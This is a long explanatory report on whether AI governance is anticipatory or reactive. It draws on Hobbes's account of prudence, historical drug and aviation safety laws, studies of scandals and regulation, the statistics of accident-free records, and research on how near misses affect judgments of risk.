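# Whether AI developers and regulators act on anticipated risks or only after incidents

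## Hobbes on prudence, and how to tell foresight from reaction

AI governance is the set of rules, tests and institutions that companies and governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. They adopt some of these measures in anticipation of trouble, and others only after a system has hurt someone or done something its makers had tried to prevent. People who work in safety often say that in any industry, rules follow injuries. If that holds for AI, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) and the governments that oversee them will do little about a danger until it has caused damage, whatever they promise beforehand.

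In this report, a precaution is a rule, test, safeguard, delay or other step that people take, at some sacrifice, to prevent or limit a harm. The sacrifice matters because a step that requires none shows little about what they believed. A precaution is anticipatory if people take it because they expect a kind of harm that has not yet occurred, and reactive if they take it because that kind of harm has occurred. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks through a limit people set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

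The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a classic account of how people learn caution from experience in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after nearly a decade of civil war. He explains what prudence is and how it differs from science in the first part of the book, which Renascence Editions hosts.

### Prudence and science

In chapter 3 Hobbes describes prudence as predicting how an action will turn out by remembering what followed a similar action and supposing that the same will follow again. Someone who has seen what happened to one criminal can foresee what will happen to the next, from the arrest to the gallows. One event becomes a "sign" of another when people have seen the two go together before, and the more often they have seen it, the less uncertain the sign. So the person with the most experience in a line of business guesses best, and quick wit can't make up for a lack of experience.

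Hobbes did not think very highly of prudence. Nobody can observe all the circumstances, so its guesses often fail, and even a correct one "in its own nature it is but presumption." Animals have prudence too, and some have more of it at a year old than a child has at ten. In chapter 8 he ties it to memory of "the like things and their consequences", which limits it to familiar matters. A farmer is more prudent about his own household than a royal counsellor is about another man's. In chapter 13 he writes that "prudence is but experience", which people gain equally over time if they apply themselves to the same things. He also held that the mind never passes from one thought to another unless it has experienced a similar sequence before. A person with only prudence therefore has no sign at all of a harm that is new in kind.

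Science, by contrast, is knowledge of how one fact depends on another, and people get it by defining their words and reasoning from the definitions. Hobbes gives the example of a triangle in chapter 4. A man without language can study one triangle and find that its three angles equal two right angles, but he has to start again with a triangle of a different shape. A man with language notices that the result depends only on the figure having straight sides and three angles. He can therefore conclude, as he could not from experience, that it holds for every triangle, including those nobody has drawn.

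Chapter 5 illustrates the same contrast with swordsmen. One has natural skill and practice. Another has the same skill and has also worked out where he can hit, or be hit, in every possible posture. Hobbes calls the two abilities "both useful, but the latter infallible." A third swordsman, who is quoted less often, trusts a bad teacher's false rules and is killed or disgraced. Hobbes thought that false general rules lead people further astray than ignorance of causes does, and that anyone who lacks a real science of some business is foolish to abandon their own judgment for maxims out of books. Those who would rather wait for evidence before regulating a new technology could cite this argument in support.

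Hobbes also set an extremely high standard for science, and thought geometry was the only science mankind had so far received. By that standard, hardly any forecast about AI counts as science. Most are arguments from causes that people only partly understand, which puts them somewhere between Hobbes's practised swordsman and his infallible one.

### Learning through pain

A few later passages in the book come closest to the claim that people learn only by suffering. The best known is at the end of chapter 18, in *Leviathan. The Second Part*, where Hobbes explains why subjects resent taxes. He says everyone is born with magnifying glasses, meaning passions and self-love, which make every small payment look like a great grievance. But people are born without the "prospective glasses", or telescopes, that would show them the distant miseries the payments would avert. This is a good description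 of why precautions are unpopular, since the burden is immediate and the harm is far off. In the same sentence, though, Hobbes says that these telescopes are "moral and civil science", which people can acquire.

Hobbes also argues in Chapter 18 that the civil war had taught nearly everyone in England that sovereign power must not be divided. He expected them to remember this "till their miseries are forgotten, and no longer", unless the people were taught better than they had been so far.

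Chapter 31, published separately by Standard Ebooks as *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, lists what Hobbes calls natural punishments. He says that every action starts a chain of consequences too long for anyone to foresee its end, and that some of those consequences are painful. Disease follows intemperance, mischance follows rashness, and rebellion follows the negligent government of princes. This supports the slogan less than it first appears to, because Hobbes does not say that those who suffer these punishments become wiser, and anyone who knows the list can use it in advance.

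Hobbes's strongest wording is in chapter 44 of *Leviathan. The Fourth Part*, where he writes that people "have no other means to acknowledge their own darkness" than to reason from the unforeseen mischances that befall them. He compares them to people blind from birth, who have no idea of the light they are missing. He is discussing spiritual error and the misreading of scripture, so applying the sentence to engineering or law is a bit of a stretch. The passage also describes how people discover their ignorance, which is narrower than learning in general. They still have to do the reasoning themselves, and the passage gives no reason to think that every new precaution must follow a new mischance.

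Hobbes also believed that reasoning could supply foresight, and his political theory depends on it. Chapter 17 opens with the claim that people submit to government out of "the foresight of their own preservation", and chapter 18 gives the sovereign the right to act "beforehand" to prevent discord as well as to restore peace. In chapter 30 he answered critics who said that his principles could not be sound because no state had ever followed them. He compared these critics to people who deny that a house can be built to last as long as its materials because they have never seen one. People built badly for a long time before they worked out the principles of building well, and he thought the same would prove true of states. He ended chapter 31 hoping that a sovereign would read the book and put it into practice.

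Hobbes did not treat early action as good in itself, though. It can be a mistake, or make the danger worse. In chapter 12 he compares people who look too far ahead to Prometheus, chained to a mountain with a wide view while an eagle eats his liver, and says they have no rest from fear except in sleep. In chapter 13 "anticipation" means overpowering others before they become a threat. Where nobody can trust anybody, this is the most reasonable way to be safe, but when everyone reasons like that the result is war.

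### The modern version

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, recently made a version of this claim. At a summit in New Delhi in early 2026, he said that nearly all the leading AI chief executives had admitted an enormous risk to humanity, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. He said one of them had told him in private that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 nuclear accident in Soviet Ukraine, "because that would get governments to regulate." According to an interview in Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the executive did not expect governments to step in before such a disaster, and saw the alternative as governments not stepping in at all.

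This is thin evidence. It is one unnamed person's private opinion, reported second-hand, about what governments will do, which chief executives do not control. The speaker also had an interest in the answer, since a company that believes only a catastrophe can bring regulation has an excuse for carrying on. The remark also combines a prediction that there will be no serious regulation before a disaster with a judgment that such a disaster would be the best case. That judgment makes sense only if the disaster leaves people able to learn from it. Russell himself told NDTV that governments should instead look at the risks now and set an acceptable level for each type of consequence.

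This executive had no trouble foreseeing harm but lacked a way to act on the forecast. In Noema, Russell says that if a company head refused to release the next system until the problem of controlling it was solved, the investors would fire that person and the company would go under. He adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. Hobbes addresses a similar difficulty in Chapter 17, where he argues that agreements "without the sword" are only words, and that people who would each like to hold back need a common power to make it safe to do so. A precaution may therefore fail to appear because nobody saw the danger, or because those who saw it could not safely act alone. Only the first explanation fits the idea that people must be hurt before they understand.

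### Three questions for any precaution

Anyone can check the executive's prediction against what companies and governments have done, provided there is some consistent way to say which steps were anticipatory. Three questions do most of the work:

1. What reason did the authors of the step give for it at the time?
2. Had harm of that kind already occurred?
3. Would the step probably have come without that harm?

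A step is clearly anticipatory if the developer or regulator taking it named an expected harm and nothing of the kind had yet happened. It is clearly reactive if they named a past harm that had in fact happened, and they probably would have done nothing without it. Whether they would have acted anyway matters mainly when a harm had occurred, because otherwise they did act without one.

In chapter 13, Hobbes describes a man who locks his doors when he goes to bed, even though he knows that laws and armed officers exist to punish anyone who robs him. If the man then adds a bolt, whether it is foresight or reaction depends on details that a passer-by could not see.

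| What happened | Reason he gives | Had that kind of harm occurred? | Would he have acted anyway? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new road will bring strangers to a town that has never had a burglary | The road | No | Yes | Anticipatory |
| Thieves rob the house next door, and he buys his first bolt two days later | The burglary | Yes | Probably not | Reactive |
| He ordered the bolt a month ago because of the road; after the burglary he pays extra to have it at once | The burglary | Yes | Yes, but later | Mixed |
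| Thieves have been coming in by windows; he bolts the cellar hatch, expecting them to try it next | The thieves' next move | Burglary yes, by the hatch no | Hard to say | Mixed |
| A stranger tries his latch at night and runs when the dog barks | The stranger | No | Not without the scare | Mixed |

Real cases often resemble the lower rows. A law or company policy is sometimes drafted years before it is adopted, and a harm can change the date or strictness of a measure whose content somebody had worked out long before. Labeling the whole process reactive or anticipatory leaves out either the earlier drafting or the harm that got the measure passed, so it is usually more accurate to classify drafting and adoption separately.

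The cellar hatch shows a different problem. Almost any harm can count as new or old, depending on how narrowly it is described. A person who wants to find foresight everywhere will pick narrow descriptions, while one who believes that rules always follow injuries will pick broad ones. The best protection is to describe the harm as the measure's drafters did, and to settle on that description before looking up what had already happened.

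The stranger at the latch is a near miss. Nobody lost anything, so the bolt counts as anticipatory under the definitions, but a real event prompted it and the householder did not have to reason very far. Near misses let people learn from experience without suffering the full harm, so they belong in a separate class when telling foresight from reaction.

Stated reasons also need some caution. In *Of the Office of the Soveraign Representative*, Hobbes argues that a declaration of the causes and motives for which a law was made clarifies it more than its wording does. Where such a declaration exists, it is the natural place to start. But people choose their public reasons for an audience, and Hobbes complained in chapter 5 that counsellors of state care more about seeming clever than about whether the business they advise on succeeds. A legislator may cite a recent tragedy to win votes for a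 bill that was ready before it, and a company may present a fix for a past failure as foresight.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the harm, so any answer about whether a measure would have been taken anyway is only probable. Dated drafts, earlier votes and budgets show whether the measure was already being prepared. The conduct of similar companies or countries that had not suffered the harm is also evidence. If they took the same step at about the same time, the harm was probably not the deciding factor.

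*Leviathan* is a mixed case by the same test. Hobbes wrote it to prevent civil war, partly because one had already occurred. Yet he argued mostly from definitions and causes, and he meant the book for rulers who might otherwise learn the same thing only by losing a kingdom. Whether a precaution comes before or after harm is a separate question from whether the people who took it relied on experience or on reasoning about causes. An engineer who works out why a boiler burst and redesigns the valve is reacting to harm, but is also doing something close to what Hobbes called science.

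## How disasters lead to safety rules

Governments respond to harm more slowly than individuals do, because they have to make rules that also bind people who weren't harmed. Usually, something causes harm, the press and public notice, someone investigates the cause, someone proposes a remedy, and a legislature or agency adopts a rule. The process can stop at any point. Deaths may be so scattered that nobody connects them, investigators may find no cause that a rule could remove, or the proposal may lose a vote.

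The steps don't always come in that order either, because specialists have often drafted a proposal before the harm occurs. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, is the best-known account of how proposals become law, and draws on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon describes three "streams" that run more or less separately. The first is the problems that officials are paying attention to. The second is proposals, which specialists in universities, agencies and lobby groups work on for years, often with no particular crisis in mind. The third is politics, meaning elections, the public mood and the strength of organized interests. An advocate can join all three during a policy window, a short period in which politicians suddenly want to solve a problem and the advocate can attach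 a finished proposal to it. People who start drafting after the disaster are often too late.

Kingdon's account does not explain why some disasters open a policy window and others do not. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to address this question. Birkland calls such disasters focusing events, meaning sudden, visible harms that draw public and political attention to a problem. In Birkland's model, as summarized in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, attention in Congress depends on media coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the disaster is felt, how many groups speak up, and what attitudes they express towards existing policy.

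The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. When witnesses at congressional hearings discussed a specific earthquake or hurricane, they mainly talked about disaster relief. At other times, hurricane witnesses still talked about relief, while earthquake witnesses talked about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal research and preparedness program begun in 1977. Earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers with a program to defend and improve, while hurricanes had no group of similar strength. A hurricane could therefore bring money for rebuilding without much change in how people prepared for the next one.

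Oil spills and nuclear accidents differ in a similar way. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended a long deadlock in Congress over who should pay for spills, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania left no visible harm to photograph, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power each claimed that it proved them right. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field, but that groups often try to contain an issue after a disaster as well as to spread it. Disasters therefore draw attention to an issue more easily than they produce new rules.

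### The sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that worked very well against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) notes that no law required toxicity testing at the time.

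"Elixir Sulfanilamide" killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It could legally seize the drug only because an "elixir" is supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. According to Ballentine, the FDA would have had no charge to bring if Massengill, the manufacturer, had called the drug a "solution".

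Physicians in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association in October 1937. Both houses of Congress asked for an official report, and a senator introduced a bill on new drugs that autumn. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, less than nine months after the physicians' reports. The act required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

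A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since June 1933, but the requirement to establish a drug's safety before sale came only after the deaths. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the 1933 bill and admits to being a biased judge of it, writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the poisonings might well have happened even if Congress had passed that bill or any of its successors. The earlier versions would have given the FDA a better legal basis for seizing the drug once people were dying.

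The drafters of 1933 left such a system out because their task was to improve the existing law, under which the FDA mainly policed violations after the event. Cavers thought that licensing would have protected consumers far better, but that Congress would never have accepted it and the science might not have been ready. The poisonings therefore made possible a stronger measure than the reformers had sought. In May 1938, the Senate passed without debate a separate bill containing the new-drug requirement, and the House put its own version into the main bill.

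It is also doubtful that the deaths won the bill the votes it needed. The Senate had already passed versions of the main bill in 1935 and in March 1937, and the House had passed one in 1936. The 1936 attempt failed largely because the two houses disagreed about whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police drug advertising. Cavers saw little reason at any stage to doubt that some law would pass, and thought the main fight was over how much of the consumer protection would survive. The FDA's *Part II*, an official history, credits public outcry with pushing the bill through Congress. But the public probably knew very little about the legislation, though it probably knew about the deaths. Cavers found that the *New York Times* had put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries in 1935.

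The disaster also did little to help the parts of the bill unrelated to it. The FDA still lost control of advertising. Apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residue, persuaded the House to let courts delay the agency's regulations, although negotiators later softened that provision.

The 1933 text was also partly a response to past injuries. To show why a new law was needed, the FDA had put together an exhibit that a reporter named the "Chamber of Horrors". It included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that had slowly killed people who drank it. The elixir led to the 1938 act's requirement to show safety before sale, but the older parts of the act were mostly a reaction to these earlier, less famous injuries.

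### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The new requirement later protected Americans from a kind of harm lawmakers had not had in mind. Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in many other countries. Pregnant women took it, and thousands of children were born with severe defects, many without fully formed arms or legs. When the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States, Frances Oldham Kelsey of the FDA did not trust the company's safety data and kept asking for more. According to Global Health NOW, the agency's powers were limited, but it could refuse a new drug on safety grounds. The company withdrew its application after the birth defects came to light.

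Kelsey at first doubted the quality of the evidence for thalidomide, and later worried about reports of nerve damage in patients abroad. She did not predict the birth defects. She could act on her doubts because the 1938 law required companies to show that a drug was safe, and did not specify which dangers they had to rule out. Congress passed that law in reaction to a poisonous solvent, diethylene glycol, but made it general enough to stop a drug with a completely different fault. A ban on diethylene glycol in medicines would have been just as reactive, but would not have stopped thalidomide.

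Patients were not fully protected, because companies could still distribute unapproved drugs for testing. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, one company had distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having infants with deformities.

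Here too, a bill was already before Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began investigating the drug industry in 1959, after investigating steel and cars, according to AIHP's *Remembering Pharmacy's Past*. Kefauver objected mainly to prices and monopoly, but his 1961 bill would also have made companies prove that their drugs worked. The bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962, and in July Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide to revive it. President John F. Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on October 10.

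The amendments required evidence from well-designed clinical trials that a drug was effective, according to RAPS's *FDA Marks Half Century of Regulation*. Before that, the FDA had judged drugs only on safety. The new requirement was an odd response to thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. It fits Kingdon's theory, since Kefauver had a proposal about one problem, and a different problem opened the window for passing it. Congress did address what had happened by adding controls on experimental drugs, including a general requirement that doctors get patients' consent. It dropped the proposals on patents and prices that had mattered most to Kefauver.

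The description of a rule drafted out of foresight but passed because of harm therefore fits the effectiveness requirement of 1962 much better than the safety requirement of 1938. Most of the harm that led to the 1962 requirement also happened abroad. A country can learn from a disaster without suffering the worst of it if its press reports it and someone has a bill ready.

### The Grand Canyon collision of 1956

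On June 30, 1956, a Trans World Airlines Super Constellation and a United Airlines DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart. About an hour and a half later they collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were in airspace where controllers did not keep aircraft apart and pilots had to see and avoid one another. A controller knew that both planes were at 21,000 feet but had no duty to warn either crew. The Civil Aeronautics Board concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time.

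Aviation specialists had worried about crowded airways for years. In 1948 a joint committee of government and industry drew up a plan for a national air traffic control system, but Congress never fully funded it. At the end of 1955 a study group under William Barclay Harding told President Dwight Eisenhower's administration that the problem had become critical. In February 1956, more than four months before the collision, Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to plan a modern system.

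After the collision, Congress held hearings and funded radar and more controllers. In May 1957 Curtis recommended a single independent agency to manage the airspace for civil and military aircraft, with a temporary board to begin the work. Congress created the board that August but not the agency. On April 21, 1958, an Air Force fighter hit a United airliner near Las Vegas, and 49 people died. On May 20 a military jet trainer hit another airliner over Maryland, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma introduced a bill for the new agency the next day, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23, 1958.

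Two years and two more collisions came between the Grand Canyon accident and the act, though popular accounts usually leave them out. The study that led to the agency had begun before the first of the three accidents. Without the accidents, air traffic control would probably still have been reformed in some way, since airlines were about to bring in jets much faster than the planes the old system was built for. But the reform would almost certainly have come later, and perhaps with less power over military flights. By the test in the previous section, the timing of the planning was largely anticipatory, though earlier collisions had helped to prompt it, and the final vote was reactive.

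### Disasters that produced no law

All three cases are famous because they led to major laws. Historians who start with an important law and look back for a disaster will usually find one, especially if they define "disaster" loosely. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) observes that scholars now routinely say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals, and that the examples include Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and Ralph Nader's work on car safety as well as the gas leak at Bhopal. If the publication of a book counts as a crisis, almost any law can be said to have followed one.

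Even if most safety rules follow disasters, most disasters may not lead to safety rules. Suppose a country has 100 disasters in a century and passes 20 safety laws, 10 of them each prompted by a different disaster. Half of its laws are then reactive, but 90 percent of its disasters led to no law. Someone who looks only at the 10 disasters that prompted laws will see a perfect relationship, and may conclude both that most safety laws follow disasters and that most disasters lead to safety laws.

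Many drug and aviation disasters did not lead to major safety reforms. While inspectors were still searching for the elixir, the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, reminded the public that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had caused many deaths and cases of blindness. In a statement that Ballentine quotes, he also listed liver damage from the painkiller cinchophen and poisonings from thyroid and radium preparations. None of these harms had led Congress to require safety tests. In November 1949, a fighter plane hit an airliner approaching Washington's National Airport, a few miles from Congress. All 55 people on the airliner died, but the crash did not lead to an overhaul of air traffic control.

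Histories that cover only laws passed after a disaster also leave out rules adopted without one. Some industries and governments have taken expensive precautions against harms that had not yet happened.

### Two centuries of corporate scandals

In *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018) counted scandals and new regulations separately, then examined which came first. They studied financial misconduct in 26 countries between 1800 and 2015, searching each country's leading newspapers and the academic literature and asking local experts to check the results. An event counted as a scandal only if it involved conduct that people condemned as morally or legally wrong, did material damage to outsiders such as investors, and caused a public outcry. They found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 new regulations.

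The study then used a Granger causality test, which checks whether knowing about past scandals improves a prediction of new regulation that already accounts for past regulation. It also ran the test in the other direction, and controlled for national income, inflation and lasting differences between countries. The test shows which events tend to come first, but it can't show that one caused the other.

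A new regulation was about 6 percentage points more likely when there had been at least one scandal in each of the previous three years than when there had been none. About 21 percent of all country-years in the data had a new regulation. Past regulation predicted scandals more strongly, raising the chance of one by about 12 points. The authors suggest that companies may move their misconduct to areas the new rules do not cover, that the rules may help regulators identify wrongdoing, or that the rules may backfire. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

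The link from scandal to regulation was also missing in many countries and periods. It was absent before 1946, appeared after the Second World War and disappeared in the data from 1970 on. By then scandals were so common in some countries that there was little variation left to study. Japan, for example, had only eight years without one. The link was significant in 14 of the 26 countries. It held in emerging markets but not in developed ones, and it mostly faded in data limited to accounting scandals and accounting rules.

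*Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals?*, a shorter summary by Hail, Tahoun and Wang, interprets the main result as showing that regulators react to events because they are less flexible and less informed than companies. The result could also mean that regulators knew about the problem but could not get a rule adopted until a scandal weakened the opposition. The study dates a regulation from its enactment, so it does not distinguish a bill drafted years earlier from one written hastily the week before. By that method, the whole 1938 drug act would count as a response to the elixir.

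The study also counts misconduct as a scandal only if it caused a public outcry. This leaves out misconduct that nobody noticed or cared about, which is where the process leading from harm to regulation most often stops. And fraud differs from a drug or an aircraft that kills people. Still, the study is much better evidence than a list of famous disasters. It supports the claim that harm makes a new rule somewhat more likely in some places and periods, and that much regulation comes without harm occurring first.

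### When harm produces a rule

The elixir was more likely than cinchophen to lead to reform. Its victims fell ill within weeks of taking the same product from the same company, and chemists quickly identified the poison. A simple animal test would have revealed it, so the rule needed was also clear. Cinchophen was a painkiller sold by many companies, and the liver damage it caused was much harder to trace. A doctor who saw one case might never connect it with the drug. Safety rules are most likely to follow when the harm is sudden, has a clear cause, and could have been avoided by a step that is easy to write into law.

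Someone must also have a proposal and the standing to push for it. Kefauver, Curtis and the earthquake scientists already had both when their disasters happened. An inquiry can sometimes supply them instead, as it did after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in the North Sea, but only if a government will pay for a long investigation and then act on it. Aviation has since found a cheaper source of proposals in reports of near misses.

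Even a horrifying event and a clear proposal may not be enough to produce a new rule. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, 54 US senators voted to extend background checks on gun buyers, but the measure needed 60 votes and failed. The strength and location of the opposition matter as much as the number of deaths. Cavers noticed that the food and drug industries had firms in nearly every congressional district and that newspapers depended on their advertising, which helps explain why a popular cause took five years to succeed. Yet the companies held back some of their opposition because they feared that winning outright would lose them their customers' trust. Industries that sell directly to the public are vulnerable in this way, especially after a disaster.

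Much also depends on whether a plan is ready when a disaster draws public attention. Thalidomide became a national story in the United States in July 1962, when Kefauver's bill was already well advanced, and Congress passed it in under three months. Supporters of a new aviation agency did not have a finished plan in the summer of 1956, and by the time they did, the urgency had faded. They got their agency because two more collisions happened within a month of each other.

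## Why experience says little about rare or irreversible harm

Congress could learn from Elixir Sulfanilamide because the deaths came within weeks and investigators could count them. For many other dangers, waiting for harm is a poor way to measure the risk. A disaster may be so unlikely in any one year that people live beside the danger for decades and see nothing wrong, or so destructive that nobody is left to learn from it.

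### The arithmetic of a clean record

If a disaster has probability p of happening in any one year, regardless of what happens in other years, the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent and n is 20, this is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. So if 100 towns each had a chemical plant with a 1 percent yearly risk of exploding, about 82 would see no explosion in 20 years. Their plants would be just as dangerous as the ones that exploded, but people in those towns would probably say their plant was safe.

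A clean record is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose an inspector thinks a plant's yearly risk of an explosion is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Twenty years without an explosion are 82 percent likely if the risk is 1 percent and 98 percent likely if it is 0.1 percent, so after twenty such years the inspector should lower the probability of the higher risk only from 50 percent to about 45 percent. If there is an explosion during that time, the inspector should raise it to about 90 percent. It is therefore reasonable for people to change their minds much more after a disaster than after a long quiet period, but by then the harm has already happened.

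Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how much a clean record can establish. After n trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, p, is about 3/n. At that failure rate, a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, doctors can be 95 percent confident that the rate of bad reactions is below 1 in 500. By the same calculation, 20 years without an accident at a plant show only that the yearly risk is below about 15 percent. It takes about 300 years without an accident to show that the risk is below 1 percent a year, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. These are upper limits, so the true risk could be much lower. An engineer may have excellent reasons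 to think it is, but those reasons have to come from understanding the plant, not from its accident record.

Pooling experience helps. If the 100 plants are alike and none explodes in 20 years, their combined record is 2,000 plant-years, and the upper bound falls to 0.15 percent. Airlines benefit from pooling more than almost anyone. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) puts the rate of fatal accidents at about one in every three million flights, yet the nine largest US airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996. Even so, the Flight Safety Foundation (2022) warns that the more accidents the industry prevents, the fewer it will have to learn from, and recommends studying ordinary flights as well. Nobody can pool experience of a disaster that would affect the whole world, because there is only one world to observe.

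### When the system keeps changing

The rule of three applies only when every trial tests the same thing. AI developers replace their models often, and each new model can do things the last one could not, so a year without incidents from one model is only partial evidence that the next is safe.

A simple way to allow for this is to count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. Suppose a developer runs 100 clean trials of every model, and the evidence counts for half as much each time a new model replaces the old one. The total then equals 100 + 50 + 25 + … trials of the current model, which never reaches 200 however many models the developer has tested. The upper bound on the risk therefore never falls below 1.5 percent. If the system had stayed the same, ten rounds of testing would have lowered the bound to 0.3 percent.

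Nobody knows how quickly the evidence loses its value, and for some dangers it may be worth nothing from the start. A model that can't design a biological weapon will have a perfect record of never helping anyone build one, even if thousands of people ask. That record is no reason to trust the first model that can. Having millions of users doesn't solve the problem either, because every copy of a model has the same flaws and users test it only in the situations they happen to put it in.

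Boeing made a mistake of this sort with the 737 MAX airliner. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), the company argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence that it was safe. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Two of the airliners crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

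### Learning the odds by trying things

All of this assumes that people draw the right conclusions from what they have seen. Experiments suggest that they often don't.

About one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A doctor who has vaccinated a thousand children has probably never seen this happen, while a parent who looks up the side effects will read about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues use this vaccine in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) to show how doctors and parents can disagree even when they have equivalent information. To test the idea, they gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a series of choices between two options. Half read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each click drew one random outcome from the option behind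 that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing an option to play for real money, at two cents a point.

One of the six problems resembled deciding whether to pay for a precaution. Students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Only 36 percent of the students who read the odds gambled, compared with 72 percent of those who learned by clicking. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one.

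Most of the students who clicked drew too few samples. The median was 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button, and a rare event usually turns up less often than it should in small samples. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option with a 10 percent chance of some outcome. On average they should see it twice, but 392 of them will see it once or never, and only 323 more than twice. In the experiment, 78 percent of the samples contained the rare event less often than its true probability implied. When the rare event was bad, students chose the option containing it 92 percent of the time if they had seen it less often than expected, and 50 percent of the time if they had seen it at least as often as expected.

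Psychologists disagree about whether unrepresentative samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's suggestion that people respond sensibly to such samples, but argue that sampling error isn't the whole explanation. Better statistics should fix most of the problem if Fox and Hadar are right, but will help less if people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen. There is some reason to worry about this, because even people who know the odds can come to prefer a gamble with a rare, large loss. When they choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the sure loss at first but switch after fewer than five rounds of feedback.

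The 2004 experiment supports only limited conclusions about governments and companies, because its participants were students playing for small sums. An event counted as rare if its probability was 20 percent or less, which would be an unacceptable accident rate in almost any industry. Governments and companies can also hire people to calculate the odds. But most of the students stopped sampling early even though they could draw more samples for free, and nobody can draw extra samples of reactor meltdowns to learn how likely they are.

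### Near misses that look like successes

Near misses are more common than disasters and do much less harm, so they can help people learn about risk if people recognize them as warnings. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, in failure, or in a near miss that only luck kept from becoming a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

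In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley found that the people who knew felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. People may therefore take more risk without having concluded, as they sensibly might, that a system that keeps surviving is sturdier than it looked. A manager may know the correct figure and still act as if the danger had shrunk.

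This also seems to happen outside the laboratory. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports on studies in which professional risk experts and members of the public took less care to protect themselves if they had been through a near miss with a flood or possible hurricane. The effect depends on how people interpret the event. In later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen made riskier decisions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015).

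NASA had a near miss of this kind in 2002, when insulating foam broke off during a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission went ahead normally, and University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) notes that there was little investigation. A few months later, foam broke off during the launch of Columbia, and the shuttle was destroyed, killing its crew of seven. NASA stopped flying shuttles, and investigators recommended 29 changes.

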